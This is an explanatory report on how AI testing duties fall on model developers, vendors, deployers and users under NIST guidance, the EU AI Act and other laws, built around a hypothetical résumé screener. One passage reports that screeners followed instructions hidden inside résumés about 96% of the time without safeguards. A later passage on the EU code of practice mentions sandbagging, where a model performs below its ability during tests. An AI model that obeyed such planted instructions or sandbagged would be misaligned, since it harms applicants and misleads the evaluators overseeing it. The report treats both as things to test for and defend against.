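# Can AI testing requirements be met? Developers, deployers and users in the AI supply chain

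## Who is in an AI supply chain, and what it takes to test

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that an AI model passes through before it reaches the people who use it or are affected by it. One company trains a model, a second builds a product on it, and a third buys and uses the product. The people it affects may not have heard of any of these companies. Laws and risk-management frameworks now assign testing duties to several of these organisations, but each has a different part of what a good test needs. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that nobody in the chain sees all of it.

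### The four links

In a hypothetical supply chain, a large AI company trains a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and go into many products. A software vendor pays for access to the model and builds a résumé screener on it. The customer uploads a job description and résumés, and the screener returns a score from 0 to 100 for each applicant, with a short reason. An employer with 600 staff and no data scientists subscribes and sets the cut-off at 70, so recruiters don't read résumés that score lower. A woman applies for a payroll job, scores 64 and gets a rejection email.

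The AI company is the *model developer*. It knows what is in the training data and how the model did on its own tests, and it can retrain the model if it finds problems. It probably doesn't know about the payroll job. NIST's *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, describes this as a general limit on testing: model developers understand the model deeply but seldom know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know the requirements but lack the technical insight.

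The vendor is the *system developer*. It writes the instructions that go to the model with each résumé, chooses the form of the answer, and can switch to a different company's model. It cannot look inside the model because it uses an application programming interface (API), a connection that carries text in and text out. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, wanted the law to discourage API access for high-risk uses because it leaves firms selling systems they "cannot fully observe, let alone control". System developers are also often smaller and less technically able than model developers, as Reed and colleagues point out, yet they do the customising for the settings where harm happens.

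The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It knows what the payroll job involves, who applied, whom it hired and how they performed. It can change the cut-off, tell recruiters to read the rejected résumés, or cancel the subscription.

The last people in the chain are the recruiter and the applicant. The recruiter is an *end user*, who operates the screener, sees its scores and reasons, and can overrule them if the employer allows it. The applicant is an *affected person*. She knows her work history better than anyone and can complain, but she can't see her score or change the product, and she may not know that software screened her résumé.

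Writers on AI supply chains use the same words for different firms. In the EU's AI Act, whose definitions the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets out, "provider" covers both the model developer and the system developer, and "deployer" means the employer. Reed and colleagues call the vendor the "deployer" and the employer the "user". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, "deployer" covers both firms that use AI in-house and firms that put it into products for customers. A sentence such as "deployers should test for bias" can therefore refer to the vendor or the employer, depending on who wrote it.

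Real chains are also less simple than this one. Engler and Renda described seven configurations. In the first, a warehouse company builds and runs its own software for assigning tasks. In another, a contractor builds a fraud detector for a bank. Under the draft law of the time, the bank would have had the provider's duties for a system it did not develop and might not fully understand. In hiring, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many smaller companies and government agencies simply paste résumés into a general-purpose model, though nobody has reliable figures because of business secrecy. This removes the vendor from the chain, and the employer becomes both system developer and deployer because it writes the instructions itself.

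### Models and systems

A *model* is the program that turns an input into an output. A *system* is one or more models plus everything around them that makes a usable product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms this way. The AI Act makes the same distinction in a recital, which describes models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, before they count as systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

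This matters for testing because the parts around the model can change the result a great deal. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built a résumé screener much like the invented one and tested it with four language models, 210 résumés and 14 jobs. They asked for the verdict in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail did, and when the model had to choose between two résumés, their order affected the choice. They also hid instructions to the screener inside résumés, as some real applicants have done. Without safeguards, the models followed about 96% of these instructions. When the researchers separated the résumé text from the screener's own instructions and specified who could authorise what, the figure fell below 6%, though the effect varied by model and setting. The vendor decides whether to add these safeguards,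 and a test of the model alone could not show whether it had.

Bias also depends on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen language models as hiring screeners, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gender gap. On race, they showed either no gap or one in favour of Black applicants, with significant gaps ranging from 0.37 to 3.01 points. Roy and colleagues, who also varied the names on their résumés, found little or no such bias in any of their four models. A vendor that switches models therefore can't rely on bias tests of the old one.

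### Evaluation, test, audit and monitoring

An *evaluation* is any structured assessment of how a model or system behaves and the consequences of that behavior. The vendor might evaluate its screener by scoring sample résumés, interviewing recruiters and working out what happens to applicants with gaps in their careers. A *test* is one measurement within an evaluation, such as scoring the same résumé twice with only the name changed.

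An *audit* checks whether a claim is true or a requirement is met, and is usually done by someone other than the party being checked. If the vendor advertises that men and women pass at similar rates, an outside firm might check this against the employer's records. New York City requires audits of some hiring tools. *Monitoring* takes place after launch. The employer would track pass rates and complaints each month and investigate when either jumps.

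Two more terms from NIST's outline help show who can do what. *Verification* means checking whether a product meets its specification. *Validation* means checking whether it suits the intended use, which NIST notes requires knowledge of the use case and of the organisation's own requirements. The vendor can verify that the screener returns a score for every résumé in under ten seconds, but it can't validate the screener for payroll jobs at a particular firm until somebody at that firm explains what a good payroll clerk does there.

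Tests differ in who enters the prompts, and the same application can score differently from one kind of test to another. In a pilot study, NIST (2025) put chatbot applications through *model testing* (a fixed list of prompts), *red teaming* (people trying to break the rules the application should keep) and *field testing* (people using it in realistic settings). It scored each application's risk out of 10, with higher scores being worse. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 in the field. An application that had to discuss television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 4.29 in the field. The pilot was small, but its results are a reason to ask which kind of test a screener has passed.

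None of these terms has a settled definition. In August 2026, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### When a duty is feasible, and when it is effective

Suppose a law tells somebody to test the résumé screener. The duty is *feasible* if whoever holds it has five things:

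1. Access to the thing under test. The vendor can run the screener all day; the applicant can't run it once.
2. Information about how it was made, including training data, known weaknesses and earlier results.
3. Capacity, which means skill, staff and money.
4. A criterion for passing, so that the tester can tell a good result from a bad one.
5. Authority to act on the result by changing the product, the way people use it, or the decision to use it.

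The information needed for testing can be hard to get. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses AI may never learn of a risk: companies further up the supply chain keep it confidential, they don't know about it themselves, or it comes from the way several firms' components interact. In the third case, nobody could have known about the risk before the product was in use. The criterion for a test can also be missing, because some requirements, according to NIST's outline, are hard to turn into anything a tester could measure.

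Castleman and colleagues devised a hiring test that a downstream firm could run without old hiring records or the vendor's data. They take a job description and write a résumé that meets exactly the required qualifications. Then they make a weaker version by removing some required qualifications and a stronger one by adding some preferred ones, so they know which candidate in each pair is better. They also make pairs with equal qualifications but different demographic signals, where the right answer is to decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs. Many of the other models did worse, and models often failed to treat equal candidates as equal.

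Suppose the employer has a duty to check, before using the screener, that it ranks payroll applicants correctly and without racial bias. The employer has the access it needs unless its contract forbids uploading made-up résumés. It has almost no information about the screener, and although it can run this test without more, it won't be able to explain a bad result. Capacity is doubtful at a firm without data scientists, but the firm could hire someone for a week or two. If the screener then scores the better candidate higher in 94 pairs out of 100, with a gap of two points between Black and white applicants, the employer still can't tell whether it has passed. Castleman and colleagues' method establishes which résumé should rank higher, but not how many mistakes an employer may tolerate. A duty that leaves this open fails the fourth condition, however diligent the employer is. The employer's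 authority is also partial, since it can lower the cut-off or decline to use the screener but cannot repair the model.

The same duty could instead fall to the model developer, which has the skill, the information and the power to retrain the model. But the developer has never seen the vendor's instructions or the cut-off of 70, so it lacks access to the finished screener, which is what has to be tested. The vendor has the screener and can quickly rewrite its instructions, but it depends on the model developer's assurances about how the model behaves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds this dependence typical of firms that build on general-purpose models. It also warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management to their users, and that this works badly when responsibility and practical control lie with different parties.

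A testing duty is feasible if someone could carry it out. It is *effective* if, in addition, the holder does the tests, the tests find real faults, and the findings change what someone builds or uses. An employer who signs a form but never uploads a résumé fails the first condition. A vendor that tests on fifty tidy résumés from its own sales demonstration meets the first condition but will find no faults. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a related problem, in which firms tune their products to the measurement and scores rise without the products getting better. The third condition fails if an auditor discovers that the screener marks down anyone who has worked part-time and the employer keeps the same cut-off anyway.

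Many feasible duties will do nothing if nobody checks that they are carried out. A duty that its holder cannot carry out might still do some good if it leads an employer who can't test the screener to refuse to buy it until the vendor has tested it.

### Who should test

There are five main views:

- Model developers should test, because they know the model best and a repair at that level reaches every product built on it.
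- Those who build and use systems should test, because the harm depends on the finished product and the job it does.
- Independent bodies should test, because a firm that marks its own work has reasons to mark generously.
- Users and affected people should have a part in testing, because they run into failures that nobody else thought to look for.
- Fewer parties should have to test, and later, because the methods are immature and the costs fall hardest on small firms.

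Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk an applicant should bear so that a small vendor can stay in business. Much of it depends on four questions of fact. Do a model's test results carry over to the products built on it? If they mostly do, testing the model once, at the top of the supply chain, is cheap and sensible, but if they don't, somebody further down has to test again. Do downstream firms have the information, skill and money to test? When the law requires testing, do firms comply and fix the problems they find? And what can be learned from banking, medicine and transport, where testing rules are decades older?

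## What current laws and frameworks ask of each actor

The EU's AI Act divides testing along the supply chain more fully than any other law, giving separate duties to model developers, system developers and deployers. Korea's framework act covers several of the same parties in less detail. The main state laws in California and New York bind only the largest model developers. The US also has a national framework for AI testing, but it is voluntary.

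### The voluntary American framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework divides the work into four functions: Govern (assign responsibility), Map (work out what the system is for and what could go wrong), Measure (test it) and Manage (act on the results). NIST's *Measure*, a page of the companion playbook, explains how to test. An organisation picks metrics, starting with the most serious risks it found under Map. It documents its test data and tools, sets acceptable limits for errors, and compares performance before and after launch. It also records any risks it can't or won't measure, and why.

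The playbook does not assign this work to a particular actor in the supply chain. It addresses "the organization", so the vendor of the résumé screener and the employer could each read it and assume that the other will do the testing. It does recommend that regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A firm can therefore follow the framework using only its own employees.

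NIST's framework has organisations consult end users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation whose system is under test decides whether it needs to hear from them. Some of the suggested actions go further. NIST recommends trying out prototypes with end users early and continuously, and invites organisations to document how far affected people can test the system and give feedback. But the framework doesn't let an applicant who wants to test the screener require anyone to allow it or help.

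The playbook also warns that AI systems are brittle and do not transfer well outside the environment they were trained in, so local evaluations are necessary. Somebody therefore has to test the screener on payroll jobs, even if the model developer has published excellent results, and the small employer still has to choose its own limit for errors.

### What system developers owe under the EU AI Act

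The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as a high-risk use, the category with the strictest rules short of a ban. If the vendor sells its screener in Europe, it is the system's "provider" in EU terms and is responsible for most of the testing.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the vendor to manage risks throughout the product's life and to test the screener before putting it on the market. The tests should help the vendor choose safeguards and should ensure that the screener performs consistently for its intended purpose. The vendor must define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, and they must suit that purpose. For example, a threshold might require the screener to rank the better candidate higher in at least 95% of pairs.

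Setting the threshold in advance stops a vendor from choosing a target to match its test results, but the vendor can still choose an easy one. The Act sets no numerical threshold, and in practice the vendor also makes the first judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor must consider foreseeable misuse and likely harm to children and other vulnerable groups, but only for risks it could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if an employer sets a foolish cut-off, the vendor is responsible only to the extent that a better design or clearer information could have prevented it.

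Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor must declare the accuracy level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The employer can check this figure before buying, but it may not show which kinds of mistakes the system makes. If 20 of 100 applicants are suitable, one screener might pass ten of them and nobody else, while another passes all 20 plus ten unsuitable applicants. Each makes ten mistakes and is therefore 90% accurate, but the first rejects half of the suitable applicants.

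The law requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, but this does not set the level that counts as appropriate. The details should come from harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards that give firms following them a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, counts one such standard for AI so far, on quality management, meaning how a firm organises its work. The other standards are still in development. A vendor preparing today has to set its own pass mark and may learn only later, from a regulator or a court, whether it was high enough.

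A pass mark would be hard to set for some products, even with a standard. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) that allocates scarce housing assistance. The agent has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to measure its accuracy against.

The vendor also does most of the checking. For hiring systems, the Act lets the vendor carry out its own conformity assessment without an outside body. This assessment is the formal procedure for showing that a product meets the rules.

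### What deployers owe

Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the official consolidated text, sets out the employer's duties. The employer must use the screener according to the vendor's instructions and assign competent people with real authority to oversee it. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the screener, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that the screener helps make decisions about them. If the employer has reason to think the screener presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities.

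None of this involves testing the screener on cases with known answers. The employer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the vendor largely decides how much checking happens after the sale. If the instructions call for a quarterly comparison of pass rates for men and women, the employer has to make one. If they only recommend watching the results, the employer could probably comply without ever testing the screener on a made-up résumé.

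Under Article 27, some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A ministry that hired through the screener would have to do one, but the private employer would not. The ministry would describe where and how often it uses the screener, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, who oversees it and how people can complain. It could draw on information from the vendor and, in similar cases, reuse an earlier assessment. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale. The assessment may make officials think about the right questions, but they can answer all of them without running the screener.

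Checking for racial bias is also difficult because the employer needs to know applicants' race, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, created an exception. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The exception itself does not require deployers to look for bias. The Act's rules on data do require the vendor to look for it, but the vendor may never see who applied to a particular employer.

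Recruiters and applicants have no testing duties under the Act. An applicant can complain to the authority, but she would have to suspect a fault first.

### What model developers owe

The Act sets separate rules for the model and the screener built on it. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. The first is for regulators who request it, and covers how the developer trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results. The second is for firms that want to build on the model, and must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties.

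The Act requires evaluation results only in the regulators' set of documents. The minimum list for downstream firms includes the model's architecture, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. A vendor could argue that it also needs evaluation results to understand a model's limitations, but the list does not settle the point. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide either set unless the model carries systemic risk.

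*Systemic risk* is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The law presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. A voluntary code of practice describes the procedure, but the duty to test is binding, and it falls on the party with the most skill and information. The tests concern dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over the model, though, so a model could pass all of them and still rank payroll clerks badly.

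### How a deployer or modifier becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same applies if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

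That last rule could apply to the small employers that paste résumés straight into a general-purpose model, because doing so may turn a general chatbot into a high-risk hiring system. The employer would have to meet the same requirements as the vendor in the earlier example: testing against thresholds, technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment, registration and the CE mark that goes on regulated products. A firm with 600 staff and no data scientists is unlikely to manage this.

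Whether the employer has become the provider depends partly on the chatbot company's documents. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if other materials suggest that such uses are feasible. The chatbot company is therefore probably the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer only a deployer, unless the company has properly excluded hiring. If it has, and the employer uses the chatbot for hiring anyway, the employer probably becomes the provider.

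The 2026 amendments require the original provider to give a new provider more help. It must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing, although it can still protect its trade secrets. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. For the employer with the chatbot, the exclusion that makes it the provider therefore also removes its right to get help with the testing.

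This result is defensible, because a company that has forbidden a use shouldn't have to support it. An employer that realises what obligations it would take on may also buy a purpose-built screening tool instead. But employers can respond this way only if they know about the rule, and one that pastes résumés into a chatbot may not think it has an AI system.

The vendor is in a better position, because a separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. The European Union added AI models to the supplies this covers, and the exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. Breaching this duty, or the duty to help a new provider, can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These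 rules help system developers get the access and information they need. A small vendor still has little bargaining power against a large AI company, though the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may publish template contract terms.

A different rule determines when a firm that retrains a model becomes the provider of a *model*. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the firm doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A firm that becomes a provider this way has to document only its modification, not the whole model.

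A vendor that trains a model further on a few thousand old hiring decisions will use far less computing power than this threshold. The extra training could still change how the model treats applicants, because the amount of computing power used is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior changes. The tests that the vendor must run on the finished screener therefore have to catch any such problem.

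### When the European duties begin

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Because the standards and national authorities were late, the EU moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new dates apply to the duties of system developers and deployers and to the rules on changing roles. As of December 2026, vendors therefore don't yet have to test résumé screeners under the Act. The duties of model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

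Products already on sale when the high-risk rules start will be exempt until their developer significantly changes the design. A product qualifies for this exemption if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market by then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A vendor that launches its screener in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could sell it to private employers for years without carrying out the tests in Article 9. A vendor that rebuilds its product would lose the exemption, which could discourage changes that would make the screener fairer.

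### Korea, California and New York

Korea's framework act, in force since January 2026, places duties on "AI business operators", which include both firms that develop AI and firms that offer products built on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that Korea and the EU are the only places in its sample with binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess large-scale risks. The Korean rules cover risks to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but do not name catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons. The act is less strict about testing. Under Article 30, operators offering high-impact AI need only make an effort to have it checked or certified beforehand, so an operator that tried and failed could argue that it had complied.

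California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical safety incidents and publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Developers choose their own methods, since the law does not prescribe a test or a passing score, but they must publish those methods and face penalties if they fail to follow them.

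New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). It also lets developers choose their tests. Illinois will require yearly independent audits as well from 2028. None of these state laws applies to the vendor of the résumé screener or the employer.

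| Actor | Duty | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any organisation using NIST's framework | Choose metrics, set error limits, test and document | Voluntary | Since January 2023; revision under way |
| EU: developer of a general-purpose model | Give information to regulators and downstream firms | Binding, with an open-source exemption | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU: developer of a model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Binding | Since 2 August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
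| EU: developer of a high-risk system | Test before sale against thresholds set in advance; declare accuracy | Binding | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU: supplier of a model or component for a high-risk system | Agree in writing on information and technical access | Binding, with an exemption for some open-source components | Same dates as high-risk systems |
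| EU: deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, suspend use if there is a risk; no specified test | Binding | Same dates as high-risk systems |
| EU: public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Binding | 2 December 2027 |
| Korea: AI business operators | Manage and assess risks; make an effort to have high-impact AI checked | Binding, though the duty on checking requires only an effort | Since January 2026 |
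| California: large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk | Binding; developer chooses the tests | Since January 2026 |
| New York: large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Binding; developer chooses the tests | 1 January 2027 |
| End users and affected people | No testing duty under any of these laws | None | None |

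### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Elsewhere, binding duties to test general-purpose AI are rare. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries without a frontier AI developer, including the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched statutes, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and kept 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They recorded every provision on evaluation and three other subjects, and noted whom each one applied to and how binding it was. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers also recorded it as a finding when a completed search turned up nothing.

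The paper identifies 136 provisions on evaluation across sixteen of its twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only four of those require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's act, apply to model developers. Of the other two, one covers the European Commission's own checks of certain AI systems before sale, and the other covers audits of impact assessments for AI in Brazilian courts. The paper is inconsistent about Korea, since its summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. If Korea's duty to make an effort doesn't count as binding, the summary is right and Article 55 is the only one of the four that applies to model developers.

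The figure of six understates how much AI testing the law requires. The count covers only provisions connected to general-purpose AI, which is presumably why the AI Act's testing rules for high-risk systems are not among the four. The sample also leaves out the United States and China. Because the researchers generally recorded one provision per section of a document, long guidance can add more provisions to the count than a short statute. Thirteen of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions come from a single state, New South Wales.

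Of the provisions counted, 43 assign testing to deployers, 40 to providers and another 30 to a national authority. Governments outside the main AI-producing countries therefore ask at least as much of the firms that use AI as of those that supply it. Ninety provisions allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap where a document offers a choice.

Most of these documents don't define what counts as passing. Safety testing is the most common requirement, with 21 provisions, but the great majority of these name the test without giving a threshold, a benchmark or a condition for failure. A deployer in a country with such a provision can run a test, like the small employer with its screener, and still not know whether the result is a pass.

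Governments can still put pressure on firms without a statute. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires government suppliers to complete check sheets, with checks before release and after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. In either case, a supplier that refuses may lose the customer.

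## The case for testing by model developers

A model gets its abilities from training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give this as a reason to consider separate rules for models, and add that no single application shows everything a model can do. The vendor of the résumé screener learns how well its model reads résumés, but has no reason to check whether the model could help somebody write malware. Neither does anyone else who builds office software on the model. If the model developer doesn't check, probably nobody will before the model goes on sale.

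The developer can also run tests that others can't. A chatbot will usually refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. A tester who can only send text and read the reply can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it. The difference matters because people keep finding ways around refusals. The developer can find out by testing a version of the model without the safety training, and can look for an explanation in the training data or the model's internal calculations.

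Testing by the developer can also cost less, because vendors don't each have to pay for the same test. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 vendors build products on one model, and each pays €20,000 to check whether the model leaks personal data from its training. Together they spend €40 million to learn the same thing, when the developer could probably do a better check for €1 million. The saving grows with every product built on the model.

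A fix by the developer can also reach all 2,000 products, while a vendor that finds a leak can only filter the output or change supplier. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that prohibited content and leaks of training data are easier to prevent in the model than through overlapping safeguards in each product. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce such imagery depends on its training data and safety tuning, wherever the model is used.

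Several supporters of duties on model developers come from civil-society groups and universities that took part in the debate over the AI Act. Researchers at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, worked with academics on a survey meant to inform the Act's code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work at The Future Society, another non-profit. These supporters argue that model developers have to do some of the testing because nobody further down the supply chain can do it, but they don't want model developers to be the only testers.

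### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how 272 experts from 37 countries divided responsibility for AI risks. In this Delphi study, experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

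The experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The study defined responsibility by how far an actor should take the lead on a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected people received 2 or 3 on most risks, and users were rated at most moderately responsible.

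Ratings of vulnerability showed the opposite pattern. The experts rated users and affected people 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while developers typically scored 3 or 4 because they face lawsuits and bad publicity more than direct harm. The applicant for the payroll job belongs to a group the experts consider highly exposed and poorly able to reduce the risk. One expert wrote that affected people lack "the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk" and that blaming them could make the harm worse.

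The paper points out that the same mismatch exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients suffer most from failures that engineers, manufacturers and regulators are supposed to prevent. Those industries use mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to keep the responsible parties careful. In AI, these are new or missing, and a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. The paper therefore supports binding duties on developers more than it supports trusting them.

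The experts also rated 14 sectors, and considered information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI, while hotels and restaurants, farming and the arts mostly scored 2 or 3. These ratings give less support to the case for testing by model developers, because the same fault may be far more serious in a hospital than in a restaurant, and someone who understands hospitals has to judge how serious it is there.

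The experts in the study were not asked who should test or which safety measures would work. A high rating could mean that developers are able to deal with a risk, that they ought to, or that they cause it, because the experts gave a single score for all three. The paper describes disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve. The sample was also uneven, since some experts had put themselves forward and 79% came from Europe or North America.

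An earlier survey addressed testing more directly. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 experts judged 27 measures that developers of large models could take against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 86% agreed that a developer's risk assessment before release would be effective, and between 62% and 87% agreed that a third-party audit before release would be. Only 1% or 2% marked each of these two measures as not yet technically feasible.

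That is a high level of agreement, but the survey told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that firms would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. Testing duties seem most likely to fail on these points. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. Both surveys measure informed opinion, and neither shows that a developer's test has prevented harm.

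### What the duty involves in Europe

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for the testing required by Article 55 of the AI Act. Developers that sign the code must complete this procedure before putting a model on the market.

The developer first chooses which risks to assess. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for others, drawing on a list of examples that includes discrimination. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the supply chain. A developer could reasonably decide that a tendency to mark down payroll clerks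 doesn't qualify. For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

The developer also has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. One level might be the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. The developer must explain why its limits keep the risk acceptable and send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. Unlike the small employer with the résumé screener, the developer therefore has a criterion for passing, although it wrote that criterion itself.

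The next step is testing, which can include question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, and *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody predicted. The testers need suitable qualifications, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most risks and methods.

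A test can easily make a model look less capable than it is. A model that fails to break into a computer on its first attempt may succeed on its fifth, or with better tools. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*. The code requires developers to be as skilled at this as the people who might misuse the model, and to guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability during a test. They must also test the model with tools and software like those in the products they expect it to be used in. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with these requirements. It describes cyber tests that let the length of a model's output vary, and weapons tests that report whether any of five attempts succeeded.

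The developer must normally use qualified outside evaluators as well as its own staff, with two exceptions. The first exception is for a model that is as safe as an earlier one, which the developer can show with quick benchmarks, provided it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen and knows of no change that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model must either have been through the full procedure or have been on sale before the code came out in July 2025, so it may never have been through the procedure. The second exception is for a developer that searches early and can't find anyone qualified. It may go ahead without outside evaluators, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

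Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. It estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm, adds a safety margin for weak tests and later improvements to the model, and compares the result with its risk limits. If the risk is too high, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the model again. Although the developer makes the decision, it sends the AI Office a report with the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and its reasons for going ahead.

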